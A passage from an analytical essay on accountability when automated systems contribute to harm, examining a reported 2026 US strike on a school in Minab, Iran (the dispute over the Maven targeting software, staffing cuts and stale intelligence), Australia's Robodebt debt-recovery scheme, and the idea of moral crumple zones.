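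The Pentagon's own findings were slower to appear. In May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so they needed further examination. But in October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account of that story, says the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Outside lawyers, such as Amann and Dannenbaum in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh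 Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), have had to work from the available evidence.

#### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably came from ordinary human mistakes, not new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the most detailed case for this view, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In this account, the base was a deliberate target, on a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined. Human analysts missed the new walls and the public information about the school. AI software that compares old and new satellite images might have detected the changes. Reviewers would normally have requested that comparison if they had spotted an anomaly in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but it is unclear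 whether anyone did.

Similar errors happened before AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had got its location wrong. The databases that should have flagged the embassy still listed its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target and tried to raise them, but the strike went ahead.

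The officials in Bloomberg's account accept that the data were wrong but also describe a failure at a later step. They say some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is not clear why. If so, the staff would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the records had been checked. That resembles the omission errors in laboratory experiments. There is no public evidence that the staff saw information contradicting Maven, so it would be misleading to say they followed it despite contrary evidence.

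Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If this and the officials' account are both true, the case fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's warning that responsibility can rest with neither a system's makers nor its users. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that doesn't establish what people believed Maven would do, which is the question here.

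The role of Claude, a language model included in Maven, is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that this strike did not necessarily involve Claude.

On the present evidence, AI did not introduce the error, but it may have made people less likely to find it. To establish that it did, investigators would have to compare how carefully staff checked similar targets with and without Maven. They would also have to separate the software's effect from that of the demand for an overwhelming first day, which officials said had reduced the time for further confirmation. Time pressure explains only part of the failure, because the label had been wrong for about nine years and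 the military had ample time to correct it before the rush.

#### Staffing and approval

Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error earlier. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that they helped commanders confirm that targets were military and compile lists of places not to strike, including schools. Officials told Bloomberg that the department's number of such specialists had fallen by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's group had gone from ten people to one.

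The cuts removed a check but may not have caused the deaths. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian casualties in Iran. If each of 1,000 targets took an hour to check, ten people would need 100 hours each, so even the old team could not have checked the whole list in the last two days. It would have had to find the school in the months or years before, and one specialist was far less likely to do that.

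According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its summary should be treated with caution. If the summary is accurate and one of those warnings covered Minab, the commanders could see that the intelligence was old and chose to accept the risk. That would change the diagnosis of the approval step to a failure of ethical reasoning by people who had kept much of their control. Better screens would not prevent such a failure. The commanders' choice would also give some support to the UN mission's finding of recklessness.

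#### Changes since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's focus on civilian protection.

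The functions address the reported weakness, but counting the anomalies the software catches does not show how many it misses. The functions could also strengthen the habit that officials blamed, because users now have more reason to feel reassured when no warning appears. The Pentagon could test for both problems by placing known stale records in a copy of the target database, then counting how many the software flags and how many of the rest people catch. The software also cannot flag a contradiction with a note it cannot read, so the gain depends on whether somebody has connected the separate databases.

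### Robodebt

An agency can also lose control by removing the reviewer altogether, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to recover welfare payments it believed people had received in error. The system used no machine learning. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply an explanation that was accepted, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

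Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The tax record would show A$26,000 for the year. The system would average this over 26 fortnights, treat the person as having earned an unreported A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and raise a debt. The tax data were correct, but the system misinterpreted them, because eligibility depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

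Under the earlier process, an officer typically investigated a mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

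Catherine Holmes's Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. No official reviewed the individual case at the calculation step, considered whether the demand was fair, or stopped it. Recipients could object, but many lacked the records, and some did not know how the agency had calculated the debt.

Later safeguards failed for other reasons. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, though an appeal might have led to a public judgment binding on other cases. People could sometimes get individual errors corrected, but the department kept using the averaging method that produced them.

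Returning a caseworker to the final step of Robodebt would have helped only if the agency had let that person request payroll records and reject the averaged income figure. That would have been expensive, and the scheme's purpose was to save money. Control was missing from the individual decisions, but senior officials still had control of the scheme. They had years in which to act, access to legal advice and the authority to stop it.

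### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. These operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators although a misleading indicator had made an open valve appear closed.

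The idea fits the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. They had a minute to decide, and they had been instructed to trust a classification that was wrong. The idea fits the Vincennes case less well. The official account attributed the error to the crew's stress, but the navy disciplined nobody, and Rogers could have waited longer before firing.

Blame for what happened at Minab could be misplaced in several ways. A finding of "human error" could blame the analysts, although one of them had noticed the changes and written them down. A finding of "overreliance on AI" could blame the staff who used Maven and leave out whoever cut the specialist teams, set the pace and left the databases unconnected. Blaming the software could also protect any commander who had knowingly relied on old intelligence, because the public argument would be about algorithms instead.

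Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test to decide whether an individual was at fault. They ask whether another competent person, with the same information, training and time, would have acted differently. Hindsight bias makes this hard to answer by discussion, because everyone involved knows what happened. The Pentagon could run the test as an experiment by giving analysts who have not heard of Minab the site's file as it stood on 27 February, with the name and place disguised, among files on 50 other targets. If most of them queried the file, the original reviewers would need to explain why they did not. If most of them approved it, future reviewers would be just as likely to make the mistake even if the original ones were disciplined.
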